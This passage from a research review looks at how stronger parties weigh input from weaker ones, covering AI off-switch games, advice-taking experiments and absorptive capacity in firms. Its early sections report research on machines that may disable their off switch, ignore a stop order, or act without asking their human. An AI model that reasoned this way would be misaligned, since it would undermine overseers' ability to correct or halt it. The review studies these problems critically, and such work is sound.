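Misjudging how often the person errs did less damage, at least for a robot that adopts whichever preferences make her orders most likely. Its choices stay the same whatever error level it assumes, whereas those of the theoretically optimal robot can change. Milli and colleagues used another property of the simpler robot to detect missing features: if its model is adequate, it should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. They had it obey for ten rounds and checked how often its model, given each order alone, would have led to the same action. If agreement was low, it kept obeying. This improved results when features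 were missing and did not noticeably worsen them when none were. They recommend aiming for robots that judge when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

### Fully updated deference

In the worked example, the machine tolerates less human error as $p$ rises, and $p$ rises as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that this defeats the purpose of making a machine unsure of its goal, a problem he calls fully updated deference. The machine lets people stop it because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, but it can learn the same thing by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it would learn nothing more from being stopped, so it will act on its best guess. A machine that foresees this already has a reason to stay switched on, so that it can finish learning and then act.

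Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded part of this. In their game, the person's choice is the machine's only source of information about $U$. If the machine had other sources, they wrote, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and the person errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the machine could disable the switch and then find out for itself with a 5% error rate, doing so would be worth 5.5.

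None of this matters if the machine has learned her wishes correctly, but it is dangerous if the machine has learned them wrongly and has no doubts. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Russell's group at Berkeley, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI would have a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but their answer would not make it reconsider making paperclips.

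Defenders of the approach reply that this is a problem with the machine's starting assumptions. If it began by giving some probability to the person's true preferences, and learned properly, it would end up doing what she wants and wouldn't need to defer. That seems right, but the off switch is there in case the designers have got something wrong, which could include those starting assumptions.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which a programming error gives the machine a wrong formula for a person's preferences 10% of the time, and the machine doesn't know that this can happen. In half of those cases, the machine ignores her order to stop and she loses 50. Her average loss from this is 2.5, and she can never gain more than 2, so the machine isn't worth using however she gives orders. If the programmers instead hard-code it to stop on command, she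 can get an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid situations in which she can give the command.

Making the machine's uncertainty permanent doesn't help either, because if nothing the person does can teach it about its goal, it has no reason to let her decide. A more modest defence is that the machine may be a long way from having learned all it can about its goal, and while it is still unsure, it has a reason to listen to her. The protection this gives depends on whether the machine is unsure about the right things.

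### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the machine does. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

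| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should say yes only when she has the new system, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Under this best plan, the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though it is trying to serve her and she makes no mistakes.

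If either side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision alone without loss. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, if the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 because the extra detail lets them divide the cases between them more precisely.

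Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, separates facts from wishes explicitly. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can tell whether the shelf bracket is sound, and the operator knows how much she minds an accident. To her, the grab is worth 430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is failing, so she values the grab at

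$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$$

Suppose the robot, the stronger party, finds that the bracket is failing, but the weaker party doesn't know this and would approve the action. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to say yes anyway, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack will probably fall. She would stop the action if she knew about the danger.

In Tong's solution, both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, so she treats a question as a warning and stops the grab. This gains 96 on average over never asking, even though the robot is only 50% sure that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop. The robot must keep quiet when the bracket is sound, because if it asked about every shelf, its questions would give her no information about the bracket and she would go back to approving the grab.

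## Laboratory experiments on how people use weaker advice

The machines in these models can calculate what another's input is worth. People have to guess, and psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments to see how they do it. Most use the judge-advisor design. A participant, the judge, first answers a question alone, such as how much money a jar of coins holds. The judge then sees an estimate from another person, the adviser, and gives a final answer. Written as a formula, the weight of advice is

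$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the judge first says $12, the adviser says $20 and the judge settles on $15, the weight on the advice is 3/8, or 0.375. If the jar holds $18, the judge's error has fallen from $6 to $3. Averaging the two estimates to get $16 would have reduced it to $2.

The weight of advice is undefined when the judge's first estimate equals the advice, because the formula's denominator is zero. It is negative when the judge moves away from the advice, such as from $12 to $10, and researchers usually record negative weights as zero. This treats the judge as having ignored the advice, although moving away can be sensible if a weaker adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the judge, but larger ones.

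### How far people move

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, judges moved 39% of the way to the advice. They moved 32% when the researchers described the adviser as low quality (a novice, for example), 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The judges' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The meta-analysis found signs that studies showing little movement had gone unpublished, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

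Psychologists usually compare these figures with 50%, the best weight when two people are equally accurate. The best weight is lower for a less accurate adviser. The next table shows the results of giving advice a 32% weight, assuming that the two people's errors are independent and that the judge alone would have a mean squared error of 1.

| Adviser's typical error, compared with the judge's | Best weight | Mean squared error at the best weight | Mean squared error at a weight of 0.32 |
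|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Twice as large | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Three times as large | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.38 |

A judge who moves 32% of the way towards an equally accurate adviser gives the advice too little weight. If the adviser's errors are 1.5 times as large as the judge's, 32% is almost exactly right. If they are twice as large, the judge gives the advice too much weight but still gains something, and if they are three times as large, the judge would do better to ignore it. Advice is less useful when the judge's and adviser's errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, putting 32% weight on the adviser whose errors are 1.5 times as large does slightly more harm than good.

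So the 32% figure cannot show that people undervalue weak advisers. Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of their results. The three averages do suggest that judges respond weakly to what they hear about an adviser. The best weight can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, yet judges gave apparently good advisers an average weight only 16 percentage points higher than apparently poor ones.

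Soll and Mannes directly controlled the accuracy of the advice in an experiment that Jaquiery describes in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*. Participants estimated basketball teams' points per game from other statistics and received advice that was more accurate than their own estimates, equally accurate or less accurate. They rightly took the most advice from the better advisers and the least from the worse ones, but even participants with better advisers gave their own estimates more weight than the advice.

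### Why people keep to their own answers

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed in 2000 that people favor their own estimates because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, so their own estimates seem better supported. *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, by Yaniv and Milyavsky, restates this explanation. People who discount advice can miss a chance to improve their estimates, even when the adviser is no expert. In an earlier experiment of Yaniv's, participants reduced their error by about 20% by considering the opinion of one randomly chosen fellow student.

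Yaniv and Milyavsky asked 170 students for the dates of 24 historical events, then showed them two, four or eight other students' estimates. The participants relied on estimates close to their own and largely ignored distant ones. Ignoring outlying estimates can be a good rule, but only if they are far from the consensus, and these participants ignored the ones far from their own. This habit does the most harm when a person's own estimate is badly wrong, because accurate advice will then be far from it.

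People favour an estimate they believe is their own even when they have no reasons for it. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which researchers showed participants someone else's estimate and told them it was their own. The participants still gave it too much weight. Knowing one's own reasons but not the adviser's may add to discounting, but it can't be the whole explanation.

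Soll and Larrick found that the weights judges give to advice on each question cluster around zero, a half and one, as Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) report in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*. This means people often choose one of the two answers instead of combining them. An average weight of 0.375 could come from judges who ignore the advice 45% of the time, average the two answers 35% of the time and fully adopt the advice 20% of the time. Across many experiments, compromise seems to be the most common response, though in some studies more people ignore the advice than compromise.

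Choosing one answer instead of averaging the two is a poor strategy when the adviser is as accurate as the judge, but a better one when the adviser is much weaker, because a simple average can then be worse than the judge's own answer. This account describes how people discount advice, but it doesn't explain why they choose their own answer so much more often than the adviser's.

One possible reason people discount advice is that doing so protects them from bad advice. Jaquiery tested this idea by simulating the evolution of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 estimates and combined each one with another agent's estimate. Agents with smaller errors had more offspring, which inherited the weight their parent gave to its own opinion, with occasional small changes. The agents could not learn which advisers to trust.

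When advisers were honest and as able as the agents they advised, the best weight for an agent to put on its own opinion was 50%. Extremely misleading advice, even at less than 1% of the total, led agents to evolve a weight of 70–80% on their own opinion, about what people use in many experiments. When 0.6% of advice is misleading, an agent has about a 70% chance of never receiving any in its life, so discounting advice can be worthwhile even though most agents that do it never benefit. Advice that was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates had a similar effect. Discounting also evolved when every adviser was honest and competent but half the agents exaggerated their confidence, because listeners then misread how sure their advisers were.

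The simulations show that discounting could be useful, but not that people do it for this reason. Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* gives some more direct evidence. Participants estimated the dates of historical events with advice from two advisers, one introduced as always honest and the other as possibly misleading. A computer generated both advisers' advice in the same way. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the "honest" adviser and 0.48 if it came from the other. The experiment was small, with 17 participants after three were excluded, but an earlier study with the same design had given the same result. Both advisers were much more accurate than the participants, so the warning about the second adviser led participants to underuse good advice.

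Morin and colleagues doubt that suspicion is the full explanation. People guarding against manipulation should distrust deliberate advice more than an opinion they happen to observe. But in one experiment, participants were more likely to follow the previous player's advice than to copy that player's action. Morin and colleagues consider this suggestive, since few experiments make clear whether the other person meant to communicate.

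Their review covers five kinds of task and finds 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs and could see other people's choices for free. Of 55 participants, 20 never looked and others sometimes chose not to, though the information would have helped them. People in such tasks learn well from their own results, so they aren't simply slow to change their minds. The same underuse appears in Japan and China, so it isn't limited to Western cultures.

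Most of this evidence concerns peers. The usual benchmark assumes that a randomly chosen participant is as likely to be right as the person receiving the advice. That is fair when two students guess the height of Everest, but much less useful for deciding how an expert should treat a novice's advice.

### Feeling powerful

Senior people may take little advice because they know more. To separate power from competence, researchers can randomly assign some people to feel powerful. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, a 2011 paper by See, Morrison and colleagues, did this in two of its four studies.

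In the first of these experiments, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Each then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Next they saw what they believed were another participant's estimates, which were actually the correct answers rounded to the nearest dollar. Those who wrote about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. Those who wrote about having power were also more confident, although their first estimates were no more accurate.

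In the second experiment, See and colleagues asked 126 undergraduates to estimate tuition fees at seven American universities. The advice consisted of real estimates from randomly chosen earlier students, because taking more advice is bound to help when the advice is always correct. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19 and the low-power group 0.25. Final estimates were off by $10,015 on average in the high-power group and $8,748 in the low-power group, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.086).

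The clearer result was that the high-power group did $1,542 worse than if it had always averaged its estimates with the adviser's, while the low-power group did $498 worse (p = 0.013).

The evidence from real workplaces is weaker. See and colleagues asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked their co-workers how open each person was to input. The simple correlation between power and openness was −0.09, not distinguishable from zero. The researchers found a small negative relationship after they adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether co-workers thought the person was a good leader. People whom co-workers rated as good leaders also got high ratings for taking advice, though liking a colleague could raise both ratings.

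Tost and colleagues found much larger effects with a similar writing task. In one experiment with 132 students, those who had written about lacking power gave the advice an average weight of 0.63, and those who had written about having it gave 0.14. In another, 199 participants guessed people's body weight from photographs. They received advice from someone who had been either in the top 5% of earlier performers or merely average. Here is how often they ignored it completely:

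| | Average adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low-power participants | 31.0% | 6.7% |
| High-power participants | 53.3% | 56.0% |

The high-power participants did not treat the advisers differently. Tost and colleagues attribute this to rivalry, since high-power participants advised by an expert reported feeling more competitive than low-power ones did. In a further experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power. Half expected to cooperate with their adviser afterwards and half to compete. Those expecting to cooperate ignored the expert's advice on 15.1% of judgements, compared with 38.7% for those expecting to compete.

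These numbers should be treated with caution. After allegations of data fabrication in other papers by Gino, which Gino denies, several co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in their joint papers came from. It lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. The site publishes co-authors' answers without checking them, and the entry is not a finding against the paper. But See and colleagues used nearly the same writing task and found gaps between the high-power and low-power groups of only 0.09 and 0.06, compared with 0.49 here, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on.

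In both sets of experiments, the advisers were other participants, not subordinates, and the feeling of power came from a memory that people had just written down. The results show that feeling powerful can make people listen less when they have no better grounds for their opinion. It remains unclear how much this feeling adds to the discounting when a senior who really is more competent discounts a junior's advice.

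### When the better member gives way

Judges in these experiments decide alone, usually after seeing a number from a stranger. When two people have to produce a joint answer, the better one often makes the opposite mistake and gives the weaker one's opinion too much weight. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China did a visual task like the one Bahrami's pairs had done, and when the two members disagreed, one of them decided for both. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each person gave the partner's opinion, and compared it with the weight that would have been best for two people of their accuracy.

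The weaker members gave their better partners too little weight, and the better members gave their weaker partners too much. Both acted as though they and their partners were about equally good. This continued when they received explicit feedback about the gap in their accuracy, and when they earned money for correct joint decisions.

This finding fits quite well with the evidence on discounting, although the two seem to conflict. In both cases, people adjust too little to how accurate the other person is. They give a middling weight to the other person's view, which is too low for an equal or a superior and too high for someone much worse. The main danger for a stronger party may therefore be giving a weaker partner's view too much weight, at least when the two have to reach a joint decision. Politeness could also explain part of the difference, since it is easier to ignore an estimate on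 a screen than a person one is working with.

### Facts that only one person knows

The weaker party may also know a fact that nobody else knows, which differs from having a less reliable opinion on the same evidence. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which they divide the facts among the members of a group so that everyone starts out favouring the wrong option.

Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates. All three know candidate B's three strengths. Candidate A has six strengths, but each person knows only two, with no overlap. Everyone sees B ahead by three to two. If they pooled what they know, A would be ahead by six to three.

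Discussion is a poor way to find this out, partly because of simple probability. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), while a fact that only one person knows will come up 30% of the time. So the group hears more about B even if nobody is shy or dismissive. Everyone also starts out preferring B, which gives them little reason to look for facts about A.

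*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right option than groups in which every member had all the facts. Groups with a hidden profile mentioned shared facts much more than unshared ones. Groups decided better when members mentioned more of the unshared facts. The proportion of the conversation about those facts mattered less, and whether people talked face to face or through a computer made no difference.

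This suggests asking each person what they know before asking what they would choose. A junior member who is asked only for a preference will vote for B like everyone else, and the two facts about A will stay hidden. Researchers have since given similar tasks to teams of AI models.

These experiments show how a group can fail to consider a fact because nobody mentions it. They provide less evidence about what happens when a low-ranking member does mention one, because the members were mostly students of similar standing. That member would also have nobody else in the room who could confirm it.

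### Answers that others can check

A weaker party's track record matters less if it can show that it is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions under which a correct answer is demonstrable:

- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to find the answer.
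- The members who are wrong can recognise the correct answer when someone proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Suppose a mathematician says that 391 is a prime number and a schoolchild replies that it is 17 times 23. The mathematician can check this in seconds without estimating how often schoolchildren are right. On the mathematical problems that Laughlin and Ellis studied, one correct member was generally enough for the group to get the answer. On matters of taste or opinion, groups tend to go with the majority.

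Groups can even outperform their best member on such problems. Laughlin and other colleagues later used a code-breaking puzzle in which ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9. Players propose sums in letters, receive the answers in letters and try to work out the code in as few attempts as possible. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two people working alone.

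Some questions have a correct answer that an adviser can't demonstrate. The coins in a jar add up to an exact sum, for example, but a judge who is told "$20" can't check it. Most judge-advisor experiments also don't let advisers explain their answers, which removes a weaker party's best chance of persuading a stronger one. In Bailey's meta-analysis, judges who knew nothing about the adviser's quality moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, and 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, where nobody could prove the advice right.

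The conditions also help explain the mistake in the operating theatre. The surgeon could easily have checked the chart, but a trainee facing a confident senior has little time or encouragement to insist.

### A revised answer is not yet learning

Weight of advice measures the change in one answer, usually minutes after the advice arrives. To find out whether judges learned anything, researchers would have to give them new questions later, without an adviser, and compare their answers with those of people who had never received advice. A judge who copies the adviser's $20 has a weight of advice of one but may be no better at estimating the next jar. Another judge may keep to $12, which gives a weight of zero, but wonder why anyone would say $20, realise that the jar is deeper than it looks and learn to estimate later jars more accurately.

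The participants are also mostly strangers. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues analysed, judge and adviser interacted only through a computer. They had little chance to learn which of them was reliable on which questions, as colleagues can over months. Ignoring a stranger's estimate loses the judge only that estimate, whereas a junior colleague whose manager keeps ignoring them may stop offering advice.

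## Surveys and case studies of firms: absorptive capacity

In most of those experiments, strangers exchanged one or two numbers and never met again. Firms deal with the same partners, suppliers and rivals for years, and they have to turn what they learn into products. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) explain why a firm's absorptive capacity should depend on what it already knows.

Their argument starts with individuals. People remember new material by linking it to what they already know, so those who know more about a subject learn more of it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, Lisp, much more effectively than students learning their first.

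Firms acquire much of this background as a by-product of their own research. Research therefore pays twice, once through its findings and once by helping the firm use other people's. In simplified form, let $M$ be the firm's own research, $O$ the outside knowledge available and $a(M)$ the share of it that the firm can use. The firm's new knowledge is then

$$K = M + a(M)\,O$$

An extra unit of research adds $1 + a'(M)\,O$ to the firm's knowledge. If there are 100 units of outside knowledge, and an extra unit of research raises the share the firm can use by two percentage points, the firm gains three units, two of them from outside. This could explain why some companies pay for basic research that their competitors can read for free.

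Researchers can't observe $a(M)$ directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory's prediction that firms spend more on research when the relevant outside knowledge is harder to absorb. They combined spending data for 1,719 business units of American manufacturers with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to their industry. They assumed that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because it is less closely aimed at a firm's needs. Each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with spending 0.19 percentage points more of sales on research, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending 0.08 percentage points less.

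Computer science was an exception, an applied field whose results resembled those of the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that it moved so fast that firms needed more research to keep up. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. The test also shows only that firms spend as the theory predicts, not whether the firms that spent more learned more.

### How much the two sides should have in common

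A firm needs some knowledge in common with a partner to understand it, but it can't learn anything from a partner who knows exactly what it knows. Cohen and Levinthal describe this trade-off inside firms. Colleagues who share training and jargon understand one another easily but may struggle to take in anything from outside, while colleagues with nothing in common can't explain their ideas to one another. The best arrangement is a partial overlap, with each person also knowing things that the others don't.

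As a rough illustration, suppose two people share a fraction $x$ of their knowledge, and $x$ is also the chance that one understands what the other says. The chance that a remark is both new and understood is $x(1-x)$, which peaks at 25% when the overlap is 50% and falls to 9% when it is 10% or 90%. The best overlap in practice may not be half, and will be much lower if a little background is enough to understand a great deal.

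A weaker partner who knows only part of what the stronger one knows is easy to understand but has little to add. People with the same training are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which raises the error correlation.

Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that the colleagues still need enough background to understand the gatekeeper. They think it is better for many employees to have outside contacts when nobody can predict who will need a piece of news. They also point to Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing, often for several years, and conclude that knowing another field superficially isn't enough.

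### Why a firm may not notice what it is missing

A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and give two reasons for it. New knowledge builds on old, so catching up becomes more expensive. The firm also needs some expertise to see why early developments matter, and without it may not realise there is anything to catch up with. In the formula above, the firm has to guess how large $O$ is, and its guesses get worse as it falls behind.

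A firm that is locked out may not recognise advice as advice, whereas people in the laboratory saw the advice and gave it too little weight. The firm's managers need not have been arrogant or careless, since leaving the field may have been reasonable given what they knew. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe a case in which managers' beliefs are more clearly to blame, because managers who think of a company as a closed system don't look outside it for knowledge at all.

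Cohen and Levinthal use the example of the calculator industry, where several firms left the market when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. But firms can leave a market for many reasons, and some are right never to return to a technology.

### Learning from one partner but not another

Lane and Lubatkin (1998), in *Relative Absorptive-Capacity and Interorganizational Learning*, argued that absorptive capacity belongs to a pair of firms, a "student" and a "teacher", so a firm can be better at learning from some firms than from others. On their account, the student learns more if the two firms have similar knowledge, similar structures and pay policies, and similar assumptions about how to run the business. For example, a drug company in which committees approve every experiment might fully understand a small laboratory's method but be unable to use it, because the method depends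 on scientists changing the plan from day to day.

*Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity* (Volberda, Foss and Lyles, 2009) describes a study of research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, in which firms whose basic scientific knowledge resembled their partner's reported more learning. A large drug company is stronger than a small biotechnology firm in most respects, but the small firm may well be ahead in the science the alliance is about.

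Later evidence gives less support to the idea that firms learn more from similar partners. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* (Schildt, Keil and Maula, 2012) measured learning by how often alliance partners cited each other's patents, rather than by managers' impressions. Learning rose and then fell over time, and technological similarity increased it only modestly. *Cross-border R&D Alliances, Absorptive Capacity and Technology Learning*, a study of the chemical and pharmaceutical industry, found that a firm's own absorptive capacity, as distinct from its fit with a partner, had a pronounced effect. Patent citations are also an imperfect measure, because a firm can cite a patent without having learned to do anything new.

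### Why good practices don't spread within a company

Szulanski (1996) reports in *Exploring Internal Stickiness* that one unit of a company often performed twice as well as a comparable unit of the same company, and that some gaps were as large as ten to one. These gaps existed even though units should find it easier to learn from one another than from outsiders, because secrecy and patents are less of an obstacle within a company.

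When a practice is hard to transfer within a firm, managers usually blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or resistance to change. To see whether they were right, Szulanski asked eight companies, including Chevron and Kaiser Permanente, to pick practices that they had transferred from one unit to another, such as procedures for developing software. He sent questionnaires to the source unit, the receiving unit and a third party, and received 271 back, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices. The questions covered nine possible barriers and how much trouble each transfer had caused, from before the decision to go ahead until the practice became routine.

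Szulanski then used canonical correlation, a method that finds the weighted sum of the barriers and the weighted sum of the difficulties that correlate most strongly. The correlation was 0.87. These are the weights on the barriers:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Unclear why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
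| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Recipient doesn't see the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Szulanski classes all of the top three as matters of knowledge, because he sees a good relationship as a channel through which knowledge passes. That classification is debatable, because units that get on badly may also be less willing to help each other. Some of the 0.33 could therefore reflect motivation.

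The negative weight means that units that were good at making practices routine had more trouble. Szulanski tentatively suggests that they still had old routines to unlearn when surveyed, only four to eight months after they began using the new practice. An expert with well-practised habits might have the same problem with a novice's suggestion.

Missing answers reduced the main analysis to 87 questionnaires. A second analysis with 142 gave the same top three barriers but a different order for the rest. Szulanski also had trouble finding transfers that had failed completely. Because the same people described both the barriers to a transfer and its difficulties, someone who had seen a transfer go badly may have concluded that the recipient was incapable. The study is good evidence that motivation is not the whole problem, but weaker evidence that it is a minor one.

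The recipients were also the weaker party, at least at the practice in question, because the companies were copying whichever unit did it best. If even these recipients had trouble learning from a unit that was clearly better, a stronger unit would presumably find it harder to learn from one that had a single good idea but worse results overall.

### Do people reject outside ideas?

Engineers have long complained of the "not invented here" syndrome, in which a group comes to believe that outsiders have nothing to teach it. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for it in 50 project teams at one American company's research site. Managers rated each team's performance on a seven-point scale. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the staff listed the people they had talked to about work.

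The newest teams scored 4.29. Teams whose members had averaged between 1.5 and five years on the project scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and the ten teams averaging five years or more scored 4.07. Members' age does not by itself explain the decline, because it had almost no relationship with performance once the researchers controlled for time on the project.

Among the 30 teams with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, those with longer tenure talked less with professionals outside the company (correlation −0.32). Their members also talked less among themselves, which surprised the researchers. *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the published version of the study, concludes that reduced communication within the team and with key outside sources best accounts for the decline in performance.

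The figures in the earlier version give less support to the part about outside experts. Among the 12 longer-lived teams doing development work, time on the project had a correlation of −0.39 with performance. The correlation was −0.42 after controlling for conversations with outside professionals, but weakened to −0.20 after controlling for conversations with other divisions, such as marketing. Among 12 technical service teams, conversations within the team made the larger difference. These groups are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that losing touch with outside experts was not the main problem. The study also counted conversations rather than rejected ideas, and a team may talk to fewer outsiders because its work has become more specialised, without thinking any less of them.

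Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, describe the opposite preference. Fresh Choice, a chain of 51 salad-buffet restaurants that was losing money, admired a four-restaurant rival called Zoopa and copied ideas from it, such as serving roast chicken and pizza. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa and the two staffs became colleagues, Fresh Choice's managers valued the Zoopa staff's ideas much less.

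They might have learned everything Zoopa had to teach, but a second case makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto developed a web service for printing, summarising and translating documents, but the company showed little interest. It valued the technology more after an outside firm, Impresse, developed it independently.

Menon and Pfeffer suggest two reasons why managers may prefer outsiders' ideas to their colleagues'. Adopting a colleague's idea can raise the standing of a rival for promotion, while learning from an outside competitor may earn the manager credit. Managers also see the faults in a colleague's idea up close, while an outsider's idea is harder to obtain and so seems more special. Two companies can't show how common this preference is, and Menon and Pfeffer chose Xerox after noticing the pattern at Fresh Choice.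 But *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) found further support for the first reason. People expected to lose more status by using an internal rival's knowledge than an external rival's, and valued the internal rival's knowledge less as a result. The difference shrank when people first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

The two literatures disagree about whether people neglect inside or outside sources, and both may be right in different settings. A research team that competes with nobody inside the company has little reason to fear a colleague's success. Among weaker parties, the status explanation predicts that a small outside firm may be taken more seriously than a capable employee. Menon and Pfeffer mention a junior American naval officer who found a way to fire ships' guns far more accurately. Senior officers rejected his method, probably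 because of his rank as well as rivalry, until President Theodore Roosevelt intervened.

*Distant Search, Narrow Attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) found that organisations overloaded with suggestions from outsiders tend to filter out the unfamiliar ones. Even a firm that wants outside ideas may therefore end up with more ideas like those it already has if it invites more people to contribute.

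### How strongly absorptive capacity predicts results

Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, combined 241 studies. Some measured absorptive capacity by surveying people at the firm, and others used records such as research spending. The choice makes a large difference:

| Measure of absorptive capacity | Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Innovation | 0.48 |
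| Survey | Acquiring knowledge from others | 0.39 |
| Survey | Financial performance, as rated by respondents | 0.36 |
| Survey | Financial performance, from accounts | 0.17 |
| Records | Innovation, firms observed once | 0.20 |
| Records | Innovation, firms followed over time | 0.04 |
| Records | Financial performance, from accounts | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.48 means the two measures share 23% of their variation, compared with about 0.2% at 0.04. The survey figures are probably too high, because a manager who thinks well of the company is likely to rate both its learning and its results favourably. In the two financial rows for surveys, the correlation is about half as large when the results come from accounts, which is consistent with this explanation.

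The figures from records may be too low, because research spending is a poor measure of what a firm can learn. *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between a firm's investment in knowledge, the knowledge it already has, and its procedures for spreading knowledge internally. In the paper's meta-analysis, investment was the most commonly used of the three and had the smallest average effect. The true relationship probably lies between the two sets of figures, but they are far apart.

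Zou and colleagues also found that bigger firms are not generally better at absorbing knowledge. The overall correlation between size and absorptive capacity was −0.004. It was slightly positive among small firms (0.08) and slightly negative among larger ones (−0.04), though neither figure quite reached statistical significance. Older firms had slightly less absorptive capacity, with a correlation of −0.04. This fits poorly with the idea that capacity simply accumulates with experience, though age and size are crude measures of what a firm knows about any particular field.

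A more recent meta-analysis, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024), combined 145 studies of 434,985 firms to examine when absorptive capacity matters most. The average effect of absorptive capacity on innovation was twice as large in low-tech manufacturing and services as in high-tech industries, and almost twice as large in the smartphone era as before or during the early internet. It was weaker where intellectual property had strong protection, as in North America and Europe. Stettler and colleagues attribute the change over time to easier access to information. But the groups of studies they compared may differ in other ways. If later studies relied more on surveys, for example, that alone could make the effect appear to grow.

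Most of this research is correlational, and causation could run the other way, since a firm with a successful product has more money for research and more outsiders wanting to work with it. Volberda and colleagues also cite the criticism that researchers have come to take absorptive capacity for granted without stating the assumptions behind it. Two studies can both report effects of absorptive capacity even though one measured a research budget and the other a manager's opinion.

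The larger difficulty is that universities, suppliers and competitors often know more than the firm about the matter at hand, so an outside source isn't necessarily a weaker one. None of the firm studies here compares how often the firm and its source were right about the same questions. Fresh Choice comes closest to a strong party learning from a weak one, since it had 51 restaurants and Zoopa had only four, but Fresh Choice considered Zoopa's menu better than its own.

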